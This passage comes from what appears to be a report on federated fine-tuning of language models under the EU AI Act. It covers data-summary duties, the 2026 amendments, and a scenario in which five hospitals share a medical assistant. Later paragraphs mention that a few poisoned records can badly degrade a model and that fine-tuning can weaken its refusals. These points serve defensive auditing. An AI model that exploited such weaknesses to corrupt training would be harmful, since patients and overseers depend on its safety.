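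| Labelling and cleaning | The programs and instructions it sent out | Confirmation that they ran, or evidence from an attested enclave |
| Quantity and suitability | Totals from secure aggregation | Counts by year, department or language |
| Bias | Results from testing the finished model | Counts and error rates for different groups of people |
| Gaps | Differences between the totals and the people the system is for | Reasons for missing or deleted records |

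Clients may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to check for bias. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), allows this exceptionally, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. It extends the permission from providers of high-risk systems to the organisations that use them, and to other AI systems and models. A hospital that uses a shared assistant could rely on this permission to look for bias in its own records.

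Article 53 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, even if nobody uses the models for high-risk purposes. Providers must document training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities, give information about the model to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

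According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary, a provider that trains on user data has to state what kind of data they are and which services they came from, but doesn't have to disclose personal information. An organisation that modifies an existing model so much that it becomes the provider of a new one has to cover only the data used for the modification. A federated server can do all of this without reading a conversation. The provider also has to describe how it removed illegal content. It can name the filter, but it can't say how well the filter worked on clients' data.

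Under the FAQ, providers may leave justified gaps in the summary when information is unavailable, but only for models already on the market before 2 August 2025. A federation training a newer model should therefore collect the necessary descriptions before training starts. Further training may require updating the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it materially. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

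Such a summary has limited value to the people whose data are in the model. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, note that one aim of these summaries is to help people exercise their rights, including data protection rights. "Conversations from a keyboard app" is an accurate description, but it doesn't tell people whether their own messages were included.

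The 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). They postponed the rules for high-risk systems because standards and national authorities weren't ready (Council of the EU, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models were already in force.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models, including the public summary |
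| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general; the EU's AI Office can enforce the summary duty |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for summaries of models on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 10 and other high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same rules for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices |

High-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply don't have to meet them unless their design changes significantly. The Council's text doesn't settle whether another 100 rounds of federated training would count as such a change.

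Data protection law applies separately. The AEPD and EDPS stress that providers remain responsible for complying with it when training is decentralised, and that each client needs a legal basis for using personal data. Whether the updates and the finished model also contain personal data must be assessed case by case. They refer to the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 on when a model counts as anonymous and how to demonstrate it. The TechDispatch is a technical report, not a policy position of the EDPS. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that proposed changes to the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, were still under negotiation.

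### Five hospitals and one assistant

Suppose five hospitals fine-tune a chat model to answer staff questions about treatment. A software company runs the server with secure aggregation and sells the assistant under its own name. Each hospital trains on 100,000 records.

The assistant may well count as a medical device. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reports that such devices remain under the AI Act's main high-risk regime as well as the existing law on medical devices, though lawmakers considered moving them out of the former. If the assistant is a medical device, the company would have to comply with Article 10 from August 2028. The Commission can limit requirements that duplicate device law if that law gives equivalent protection.

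Only the hospitals can check the data. Each could run the company's safety filter and have staff review a random sample. If a reviewer reads 300 records and finds nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful records is 1%, which still allows 1,000 in a set of 100,000. That is far more than the 10 to 100 that can badly degrade a model when one party trains it alone. Lowering the limit to 100 harmful records would require reading about 3,000 and again finding none, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. This is feasible, but it still can't rule out a handful of dangerous errors.

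The company can test general safety with its own requests, but the hospitals need to test medical answers because the company has no examples of their work. If each of five hospitals asks 200 questions and clinicians find no dangerous answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of dangerous answers is 0.3% across all 1,000 questions and 1.5% for any one hospital. Article 10 of the EU AI Act also covers testing data, so the hospitals should record how they chose the questions.

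**Who is responsible for a harmful output?** Suppose the assistant recommends a dangerous dose to a nurse at the fifth hospital because the third hospital's records include an outdated dosing table. The nurse's hospital has logged the question, the answer and the model version. The company tests earlier versions with the same question and finds that the error first appeared after round 40. All five hospitals took part in that round, and the company has only the sum of their updates.

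The company could train five more models, each without one of the hospitals, and see which one gives the right dose. This would take nearly as much work as four more complete training runs. It could also weaken privacy, because if the hospitals repeat the first round exactly, subtracting the new sum of updates from the old one gives the missing hospital's update. Asking each hospital to search its own records for the drug would take less work and be safer.

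Contracts can require that search, along with a description of each hospital's data, regular reviews by an outside auditor who works on the hospital's premises, and prompt reports of dangerous answers. They can also give the company the right to exclude a member and specify who pays for each kind of failure. Such contracts suit hospitals well because hospitals are few, easy to identify and already accountable for how they handle records. Unlike any test on an update, an auditor can read the original text and ask the people who wrote it what it means.

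The objection to dividing responsibility by contract is that each party may end up with too little of it. The company never saw the data, each hospital saw only its own, and the auditor saw a sample. All of them may have done what they promised. Possibly no one is at fault, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and contributions that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The nurse's hospital might then spend years arguing with four other hospitals and the company about a cause that the federation designed its system not to record.

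This objection is strong when liability depends on finding the cause, but much weaker if one organisation is responsible for the decision to release the model. The company can refuse to release the model because the tests are too limited or the audits too vague, without knowing what is in any record. It can then recover its costs from a hospital if the cause is found. The hospitals remain responsible for how their staff use the answers. Whether a patient can claim compensation from the hospital or the company depends on national law.

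A federation of phones has no equivalent of the local audit. The phones belong to members of the public, who can't systematically review their messages for dangerous content. The AEPD and EDPS note that they also generally lack the expertise and resources that organisations use to secure their systems. The provider alone would be responsible for the model, and would have only its own tests and whatever totals the phones return.
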